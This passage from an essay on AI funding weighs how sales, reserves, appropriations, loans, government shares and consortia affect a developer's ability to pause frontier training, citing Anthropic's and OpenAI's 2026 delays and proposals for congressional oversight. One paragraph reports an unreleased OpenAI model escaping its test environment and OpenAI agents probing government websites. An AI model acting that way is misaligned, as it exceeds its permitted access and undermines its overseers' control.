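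Larger companies now have enough savings to go further. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warned in its filing that it would lose to rivals if it failed. Its reserves and the proceeds of its listing come to more than $230 billion. If it stopped all sales tomorrow and its costs other than compute commitments stayed at the third-quarter level, that money would cover those costs and the commitments for roughly two years, which is longer than Gan's whole takeoff.

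Anthropic would be taking an enormous risk if it stopped serving customers. Its share price would probably collapse, its customers would move to competitors, and it would need to build a far more capable AI before its money ran out. But a private company could, in principle, operate without customers throughout a short takeoff, using money that investors have already provided.

OpenAI is less able to withhold its models because customers supply about 44 percent of the roughly $80 billion it spends in a year. Without that revenue, its latest $20 billion funding round would cover about three months of spending.

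## Whether budget funding makes it easier to slow down or stop

A company that falls behind its competitors loses customers, so it has a financial reason not to delay its next model. A closed, government-funded project has no customers, so it might be easier to stop for a few months if its AI looked dangerous. But legislators would expect results for their money, and if they wanted to beat China, they could respond to a pause by cutting part of the project's budget for the next year.

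### What a pause costs

Suppose a company's revenue triples every year because its models keep improving, and it delays its next model by six weeks. If every later model is also six weeks late, revenue on any given date will be about 12 percent lower than it would have been. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales, the loss would be roughly $8 billion a year. It would be larger if customers left for a rival, and smaller if some growth came from new uses for existing models.

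A company that slows down or stops still has to pay for the compute it has already ordered. A fall in its share price would also make it more expensive to raise money or to pay staff in shares. A project funded by appropriations has none of these problems.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says a single government project could also decide which dangerous capabilities should trigger a pause without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake it. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, by contrast, let the company lower its safeguards if such a competitor overtook it. But this advantage comes from having no domestic rivals, so a merged company funded by sales would have it too.

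A pause would still cost money under public funding, because chips lose value while they sit idle. At *GATE*'s rate of 30 percent a year, $300 billion worth of chips would lose about $12 billion in value in six weeks. A company that stops training can use its chips to serve more customers, and Anthropic was paying extra for compute at short notice as recently as the third quarter. A closed project could only move its chips to other research, such as safety experiments.

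### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy, and to make the model more reliably behave as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay and is moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work.

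Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher and closed up almost 16 percent. A South Korean market report, 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, suggests that the decision increased trust in the company, and that bargain hunters were also buying after the price fell below its initial $83 the week before. Other AI shares also rose that day, with Alphabet's up 7.4 percent.

Investors may also have known about the delay already. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned a delay of that length, apparently the same one. The prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress and hurt its revenue, and people bought the shares anyway. So the jump in price doesn't prove that investors like delays, but a delay of this length clearly didn't deter them.

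OpenAI has also paused training, although it depends on investors for more than half of its spending. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped frontier training in the summer after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. It stopped again in September after its agents probed government websites. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI was reacting to incidents, and continuing might also have driven customers away.

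Anthropic is freer to pause than most listed companies. Its directors must weigh the public benefit as well as profit, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company has authority over some board seats. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but they can't withdraw their money from the company. In that respect, Anthropic's reserves are a more secure source of funding during a pause than an annual appropriation.

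### How much time the delay bought

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, using the models it already has.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead over its competitors and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

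The delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another said that moving staff was a real sacrifice. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

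Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses Lifland's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

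A waiting period is easier on a commercial developer than on a closed project. It restricts research but not sales, so the company can earn money from a new model while it waits. A closed project could only test the model or use it for safety research.

None of this shows whether a company could afford a long pause. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic could keep paying until 2029 or 2030 for the compute it has ordered if its sales stayed at their third-quarter level. But sales would probably stay at that level only if its competitors also stopped improving their models.

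Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to do it alone. Anthropic has argued that a pause would last only if the leading laboratories joined it and could prove that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable limits instead of each company's ad hoc decisions. A law that bound every developer could set such limits without changing who pays for the chips.

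### A project that has to beat a rival

The US-China Commission presented its proposed programme as a race. Legislators who funded such a race would judge the project by its lead over China, so they would see a pause as a failure.

Suppose a project with a budget of $300 billion a year stops for six weeks and spends nothing. It would have about $35 billion left over, and its opponents in Congress could argue that it never needed the money. Congress has cancelled uncommitted funds before. The project could avoid this by continuing to buy chips during the pause, but next year it would have to ask for more chips while some of its existing ones stood idle. A director who expected these problems might sign contracts early and put off any pause until after the budget vote.

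The project would also have a financial reason to exaggerate how close its rival was. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends keeping the people who assess foreign AI programmes strictly separate from those who build the AI. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious.

Better information about a rival might not be enough to stop a project that already has staff, factories and a budget. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but the project continued. The United States was still at war with Japan, and officials feared an investigation if the project failed.

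Private developers also use the argument about rivals. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. But Anthropic's customers don't buy Claude to beat China, so most of them would keep paying if the company slowed down and its models were still competitive. If a project funded to win a race slowed down, it would risk losing the justification for its budget.

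### Forethought's case for and against one project

Forethought found that merging Western developers into one project would make it easier to slow down in some ways and harder in others. A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete for resources. It would also end some useful competition, which leads companies to examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make safer products when customers can tell the difference.

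A merged project might also have a longer lead over China and could use part of it to pause. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Pooling the chips of the five largest US developers would equal about 11 months of compute growth. If a month of compute growth brought a month of progress and China did not respond, the lead would grow to 17 to 23 months. That would allow a much longer pause than any company could risk now, though still far short of the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

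China might well respond to a centralised government project by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the project's model or blockading Taiwan. Centralising might slow AI development even if nobody intended it to, because of bureaucracy and because fewer independent teams would be trying new ideas. Forethought also warns that a pause could become politically harder even with a longer lead, because the government would have created the project to win a race.

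Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but it is very uncertain. It expects how well a project is designed to matter more than how many projects there are. Most of its points are about merging projects, not where the money comes from. The main exception is the political difficulty of pausing, which would be greater if the project needed a new appropriation every year.

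### Conditions that legislators could set

A closed project would answer to fewer outsiders than a company does. Forethought points out that without competing projects, fewer people would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct.

Legislators can attach conditions to funding. Since 2011, for example, Congress has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China without special permission. It could similarly forbid an AI project from spending anything on a large training run until independent experts approve it. Government auditors can also demand records from projects that receive public money.

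Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised US project, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Hastings-Woodhouse's report doesn't cover whether Congress could enforce these features through the budget. The last column of the table gives a rough assessment.

| Feature | What it involves | Could Congress enforce it by withholding money? |
|---|---|---|
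| Reporting of dangers | Technical teams report at regular intervals, when compute grows by a set factor, and when a model shows a listed capability. Staff can dissent safely. | Partly. Congress can demand regular reports before it pays, but won't know about a danger that nobody reports. |
| Pause rules | Technical staff can halt training at once. Teams must show that it is safe before they move to the next stage. | Yes for planned stages, no for emergencies. |
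| Expert board | Civilian experts approve or block large training runs and some uses of new models. | Partly. Congress can refuse to fund a run without the board's approval, but needs a law to give the board its powers. |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A specialised inspector checks the safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk. | Yes. Congress can fund the inspector separately and stop payments if the project refuses access. |
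| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks foreign AI and plans for emergencies. | Partly. Congress can insist on a separate office, but not on accurate estimates. |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries keep to an AI agreement. | Yes. Congress can make other payments depend on this work. |
| Limits on automated research | The board limits what AI researchers may control and how much they may speed up the work. | Barely. Congress can demand a plan, but spending records won't show whether the project follows it. |

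Budget conditions work best before a big training run. The run occupies a large share of the project's chips for months, so an auditor can easily see whether it has started. Once the model exists, researchers can use it on chips the project already has, and their spending will look much the same as before. A ban on using public money this way would still apply, but someone would have to discover the breach. Congress would therefore have the least control over the use of new models for research, and Lifland's estimates suggest delaying that use would gain the most time.

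Annual votes are also slow compared with a takeoff. Congress would pass only one or two regular budgets during an 18-month takeoff. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of AI that makes development 30 times as fast, which could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review to keep up. At that speed, the project would do in a month what used to take two and a half years. Congress would have to write its conditions in advance and leave people inside the project to enforce them.

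Some of the conditions would cause delays. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe, before each stage. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete one for AI much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore expects that pauses will probably be necessary, and that following the rules would delay AGI until researchers make breakthroughs in safety. Legislators who set these conditions would have to keep funding the project during the pauses.

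Congress could also end the project. If the project held nearly all of the country's frontier compute and the law barred private developers from replacing it, one decision could stop frontier development in the United States. Investors can't do that by abandoning a single company, because its competitors would continue. But legislators who feared China would be reluctant to close their only project, and its managers would know this, so a threat to withhold money for one training run would be more credible than a threat to end the project.

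### Three premises that decide the matter

Whether legislators would support a pause depends mostly on what threat they perceive. If they mainly fear losing control of AI, they will see a pause as evidence that the project is doing its job, but if they mainly fear China, they will consider replacing the director. They might still accept a pause if China agreed to one too and inspectors could verify it, so verification research matters even to people who want the United States to stay ahead.

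The length of the funding commitment matters too, because a project that pauses for a year has to get through at least one budget vote. With five years of funding, the project could pause without asking Congress for more money, but Congress would find it harder to force a pause by refusing to pay. Congress could solve this by approving several years of money at once, releasing it in stages as the project passed safety reviews, and letting the project keep whatever it hadn't spent, so that a delay wouldn't reduce its budget.

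Finally, if Congress hears only from the project's managers, it can't tell a careful pause from a failed training run, or steady progress from an unreported danger. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish the unclassified parts of those reports within 60 days. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the inspector general's office has enough AI expertise to judge a project like this, and recommends appointing a special inspector, as Congress did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

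## Arrangements that mix public money with sales

A developer can combine sales revenue with government appropriations. The possible mixes range from today's private developers, which rely almost entirely on sales, to a closed project that Congress pays for. In between, a government can buy a developer's services, lend it money, own part of it or share its costs.

| Arrangement | Who pays for compute | Who bears losses | Are customers needed? | Effect on the revenue loop |
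|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and private investment | Customers and investors | Investors and lenders | Yes | Intact |
| Government as large customer | Customers, including agencies, and investors | Investors | Yes, but fewer private ones | Strengthens the link from better AI to revenue |
| Government loan or guarantee | Lenders first, then customers as the company repays | Shareholders, then taxpayers | Yes, to repay the loan | Weakens the link from expected sales to investment |
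| Government buys new shares | Taxpayers, customers and other investors | All shareholders | Yes | Adds money once |
| Government receives existing shares | Customers and investors, as before | All shareholders | Yes | Adds no money, and may weaken investment |
| Consortium with a public sponsor | Government and member companies | Both | Yes, for the members | Weakens the link from sales to shared research |
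| One company that still sells | Customers and investors | Shareholders | Yes | Strengthens access to capital, weakens pressure to release |
| Body owned by its users | Members, according to use | Members | Yes | Links each member's contribution to its use |
| Appropriations only | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | No | Cut |

When AI improves, a mixed project's funding responds at a rate between the market's and the legislature's. Suppose a share m of the money comes from customers and investors, and the budget response is b. Relative to the market's, the combined response is

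m + (1 − m)b

In the earlier example with a software loop of 0.6, the acceleration sustained itself if this figure reached 0.8. Private money would have to supply 60 percent of the total if the government's budget response were 0.5, or 80 percent if the government's contribution were fixed. These shares would change over time because private money would grow faster.

A government could also match every private dollar spent on computing power. That would double total spending once, but a given improvement in AI would still raise the total only by the same percentage as it raises private spending now.

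### The government as a customer

American arms makers show how much influence a large customer can have. Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that the US government controls companies such as Lockheed Martin more closely than it controls most private firms because it is their main buyer. It also decides who gets a security clearance, places its own staff at their sites and limits what they can share with foreigners.

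AI developers depend far less on government sales. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $200 million on compute in less than two days. Agencies would have to spend about $34 billion a year to provide half of Anthropic's current revenue.

A developer with many other customers can turn the government down, which would be much harder for a company that earned most of its money from one department. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fought Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Gizmodo (2026). By June the dispute seemed to be easing, and the White House was trying to speed up national security agencies' use of AI.

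NASA has used purchases to help a supplier grow without covering all its costs. From 2006 it paid SpaceX $396 million towards a new rocket and cargo capsule, in instalments tied to technical milestones. SpaceX and its investors paid the rest. NASA then bought cargo flights, while SpaceX sold launches on the same rocket to satellite companies. Under a similar contract for AI, a government could pay for computing power as a developer's models passed agreed tests, and the developer would still need other customers.

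If the government became the only customer, the developer could keep its models from everyone else. But the agencies buying access would pay with appropriated money, so the developer would depend on the same annual votes as a government laboratory.

### Loans and guarantees

A government loan can pay for a data centre before its customers arrive. Loans already support the electricity supply for AI. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years.

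Loans are attractive to legislators because they need a much smaller appropriation. Under a 1990 law, Congress must appropriate only the expected cost of a federal loan, which is mainly the money the government expects to lose. If officials expect to lose 10 percent, an appropriation of $24.4 billion supports $244 billion of loans, which equals a year of spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP.

The expected loss would be hard to estimate for AI. When a few borrowers fail, a lender can normally count on most of the others doing well, but a fall in demand for AI would hurt all the data centres at once. Chips are also poor security for a long loan. Suppose a ten-year loan covers 80 percent of their price and is repaid in equal yearly amounts. After three years, the borrower still owes 56 percent of the original price, while the chips are worth about 34 percent of it at *GATE*'s rate of depreciation.

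Under a loan guarantee, private lenders provide the money and the government repays them if the borrower can't. In 2009, for example, the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar panel maker Solyndra, which went bankrupt two years later. The borrower still needs sales to repay its debts, but its lenders have less reason to check whether those sales are likely. Companies could therefore build computing power further ahead of adoption than they do now.

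OpenAI, which borrows at high rates, would gain more from a government loan guarantee than Anthropic would. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9 to 5 percent, OpenAI would save $4 billion a year, or about a month of its planned compute spending for 2026.

### New shares and existing shares

A government stake can pay for compute if the government buys new shares, because the company receives the money. If the government takes existing shares, it gains ownership and a claim on future profits, but the company has the same cash and chips as before.

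Malay Mail (2026) reports that the Trump administration took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and announced an investment of about $10 billion for American factories. Eight months later the stake was worth more than $50 billion. Intel issued new shares to the government, which paid for them largely with grants it had already promised.

The plans for AI companies mostly involve the companies giving the government shares for free, which would raise no money for compute. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that officials and executives were discussing a voluntary transfer of shares, with the returns perhaps going to American households as dividends. OpenAI later proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites a CNBC estimate that this stake would be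 worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. If the government instead paid that sum for new shares, OpenAI could cover about ten months of the compute it planned to buy in 2026.

A stake that the government gets for free could still affect compute indirectly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. The government might approve data centres faster or buy more from the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that the government would have a financial interest in its decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. If it ordered a delay, its shares could lose value.

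Investors might also fear that the government would take more shares later. If they saw a 20 percent chance that Congress would take half of their shares without payment, they would pay about 10 percent less for the shares. A company would then have to sell about 11 percent more shares to raise the same amount. This would make fundraising more expensive, but it would not stop a company like Anthropic from raising money.

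### The 2026 debate on public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI companies had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, largely without permission or payment, so the public should own half of them. The government would have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board.

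The bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A commission of seven would manage the shares and use the shares' voting rights to block harmful decisions, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders said the public "must have the ability to slow it down". The bill could therefore affect a takeoff more through the commission's votes than through money.

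The payments that Sanders promises could reduce spending on chips, although the tax itself would neither buy nor remove any. A 5 percent annual dividend from a $7 trillion fund comes to $350 billion, or more than $1,000 for each American. If the companies paid dividends at that rate to all shareholders, they would pay out $700 billion a year, not far below the $828 billion that the five largest technology companies may invest in 2026. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would then compete for investors' money with companies selling shares to buy compute.

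Another part of the bill would make large companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Google and Meta now pay for much of their AI with profits from advertising. After a split, their AI businesses would depend more on their own sales and on outside investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would shrink if the share price fell, and households that had come to expect a yearly payment would probably press Congress to make up the difference.

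David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, did not support Sanders' proposal, and called himself no fan of socialism, but he could see why it appealed to people, including many on the right. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment, and wrote, "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his warnings that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun, and that a government-controlled AI could watch citizens and rewrite history.

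The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to every form of government ownership. In its *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. In the institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, he adds that companies would try harder to please officials than customers, that politicians could influence what models produce, and that unprofitable companies with public shareholders might ask for a bailout.

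The bailout objection applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, whose customers cover nearly all of its costs. A bailout would also turn a stake that had cost nothing into a source of money for compute and soften the company's budget constraint.

*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, praises Sanders's goals of democratic control and shared wealth but rejects stock ownership as the way to reach them.

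The administration has acquired shares in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Its officials have disagreed about what to do with shares in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

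In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories. Asked about taking shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. The debate did not deter investors from Anthropic's November listing, perhaps because few expected Sanders's bill to pass.

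### A consortium with a public sponsor

In a consortium, companies share some research and a government pays part of the cost. Fourteen American chip companies, for example, founded Sematech in 1987 to compete with Japan. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year and the members roughly matched it. The companies worked together on manufacturing methods but kept selling their own chips.

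The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech, a semiconductor consortium partly funded by the US government, led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million. The companies may have saved this money by no longer duplicating one another's work, which would be a gain. But if companies in an AI consortium made similar cuts, a government contribution of $100 billion might raise total spending on compute by much less than $100 billion.

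*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a larger partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project, and its sponsors would gradually invest more if the pilot went well. Remaining frontier projects would join later, and agreements with adversaries would come last. Members would take part mainly to get advanced chips. Investing in stages would limit the sponsors' losses but would also make the project slow to respond to a takeoff that had already started.

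Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enormous sums from private investors, so a shortage of money is now a weaker argument for a partnership between governments and companies than security or safety. In the Genesis Mission, by contrast, companies contribute to a government programme.

### One company that still sells

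Bostrom describes a way to consolidate AI development without government funding. A single publicly traded company, "AGI Corp", would be based in the United States and sell shares around the world, even to rival governments, perhaps limiting any one country to 20 percent. It could buy its competitors if the government agreed not to enforce antitrust law. Bostrom is neutral on whether one company would be better than several, but notes that several would be closer to the present situation.

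AGI Corp would get its money from investors and customers, and its shareholders would bear any losses. The government could add subsidies and tax breaks, or restrict competitors' access to chips. With this support, the company might be able to raise capital cheaply.

A merged company would still need a lot of capital. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion of revenue and $41 billion of operating costs, so customers would have covered about two thirds of a combined company's costs. A merger could save money by ending duplicate training runs, and a company without close rivals could charge more. But higher prices would reduce use, and a company with fewer competitors would be under less pressure to release new models quickly.

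Investors would also need to believe that the government wouldn't seize the company once it became valuable. To reassure them, Bostrom suggests public pledges, treaties and data centres in several countries. In a more elaborate version, foreign governments would hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would stop working unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. Wide ownership would help too, because influential people in many countries would lose money if the government took over. These protections would make investment safer but would also make it harder for the United States to switch the project to public funding later.

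The US government could still regulate the company, block dangerous products and halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff might call for much closer involvement, with government representatives inside the company or a board that monitors it continuously.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, shows how countries can share the cost of a business that charges for its services. It began in 1964 under American leadership. Congress had created the US member, a company called Comsat, but Comsat raised its $200 million of starting capital by selling shares to telephone companies and the public.

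From 1973, each Intelsat member's share of the investment depended on its share of use, so a member with 10 percent of the traffic provided about 10 percent of the capital. Intelsat charged for its circuits, used the income to cover its costs, and returned the rest to members in proportion to their investment. It aimed for a return of 14 percent a year.

Suppose an AI project with the same rules needed $300 billion for compute. A member with 10 percent of the use would pay $30 billion. If its share later rose to 15 percent, its total contribution would rise to $45 billion, and members whose shares had fallen would get some of their money back. Each member's contribution would depend on its share of use, but the members would still have to agree on the total. If they all used twice as much AI, their shares would stay the same, and the project would get more chips only if they voted to expand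 it.

Intelsat's members bore the losses if a satellite failed or demand fell short, and they had a reason to use the system because they owned it. Voting power depended on investment and use, although a second chamber gave each country one vote. Bostrom points out that a similar AI project might appeal to countries that didn't want to pay US tax on their share of the profits. But a treaty would take time, governments might struggle to find the money, and members could build rival systems, as several did during Intelsat's lifetime. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

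### State funds and company spending in China

China combines public and private money on a large scale. In 2025 Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) that year. Government sources would provide up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) and the big internet companies about $24 billion. The state's share would then be around 60 percent, whereas private companies pay for nearly all of the AI expansion in the United States.

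| Source of money | Amount | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund, from the finance ministry, state banks and others | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Set up in 2024 |
| National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Set up in 2025 |
| Alibaba's spending on AI and cloud computing | At least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) | Three years from 2025 |
| ByteDance's planned capital spending | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | 2026 |

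The Financial Times reported ByteDance's plan in December 2025. These amounts should not be added together, because they cover different periods and some of the AI fund's money came from the chip fund.

Chinese developers still need customers. Z.ai, for example, sells its models, but it also raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors including state-backed funds in Hangzhou. Several cities give companies vouchers towards the cost of renting compute, which strengthens the link from better AI to revenue.

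Local governments have also paid for data centres that attracted few users. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that as much as 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. Public investors and property developers had often built it without knowing what AI companies needed. Private investors also make such mistakes but usually stop funding them sooner.

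Chips are scarce in China, so public money may contribute more to a takeoff by funding chip factories than by funding data centres. However, the chip fund's investments will take years to produce results.

### How likely a US-led project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where participants estimated the probabilities of several of these arrangements. They had to assume an AI system that made AI research ten times as fast would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that a US government-led project would build it.

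The workshop had 11 participants: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They met online for three hours and used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Each made a private forecast, saw the others' forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, and joined a discussion before making a final estimate. The protocol doesn't require agreement. The 34 percent is the mean of the participants' individual median estimates.

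| Form of government-led project | Probability | Could customers still help to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | Yes, if members kept selling |
| Single private contractor | 9% | Yes |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | Only if the government chose to sell access |
| Private project that the government nationalises partway through | 4% | Only if the government chose to sell access |
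| Private company that the government compels to do the work | 3% | Yes |

Government laboratories and nationalisation together account for only 8 of the 34 percentage points. Participants thought the government would prefer to use private expertise and avoid picking one winner. One noted that a consortium might need the government only to coordinate it, so Congress would not have to approve massive spending. Another doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with frontier companies.

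The 34 percent refers to government-led projects, and a project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. That definition could include a company whose customers paid for all its chips, and it would exclude one that received all its money from Congress but made its own decisions about training. The 34 percent is therefore not the probability that appropriations will replace sales.

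The estimate is also very uncertain, with an average 90 percent range of 11 to 61 percent. Experts put the probability at 40 percent and forecasters at 28 percent, and discussion changed few minds. Historical comparisons conflict, since governments led 78 percent of the very expensive projects in the sample but only 23 percent of past AI developments. There is little evidence that this kind of exercise predicts events a decade ahead. The definition also excluded systems that the government acquires after a company has built them.

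Participants gave a 46 percent chance that, if a government-led project built the system, the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it. Three cited the Defense Department's large budget and bipartisan support.
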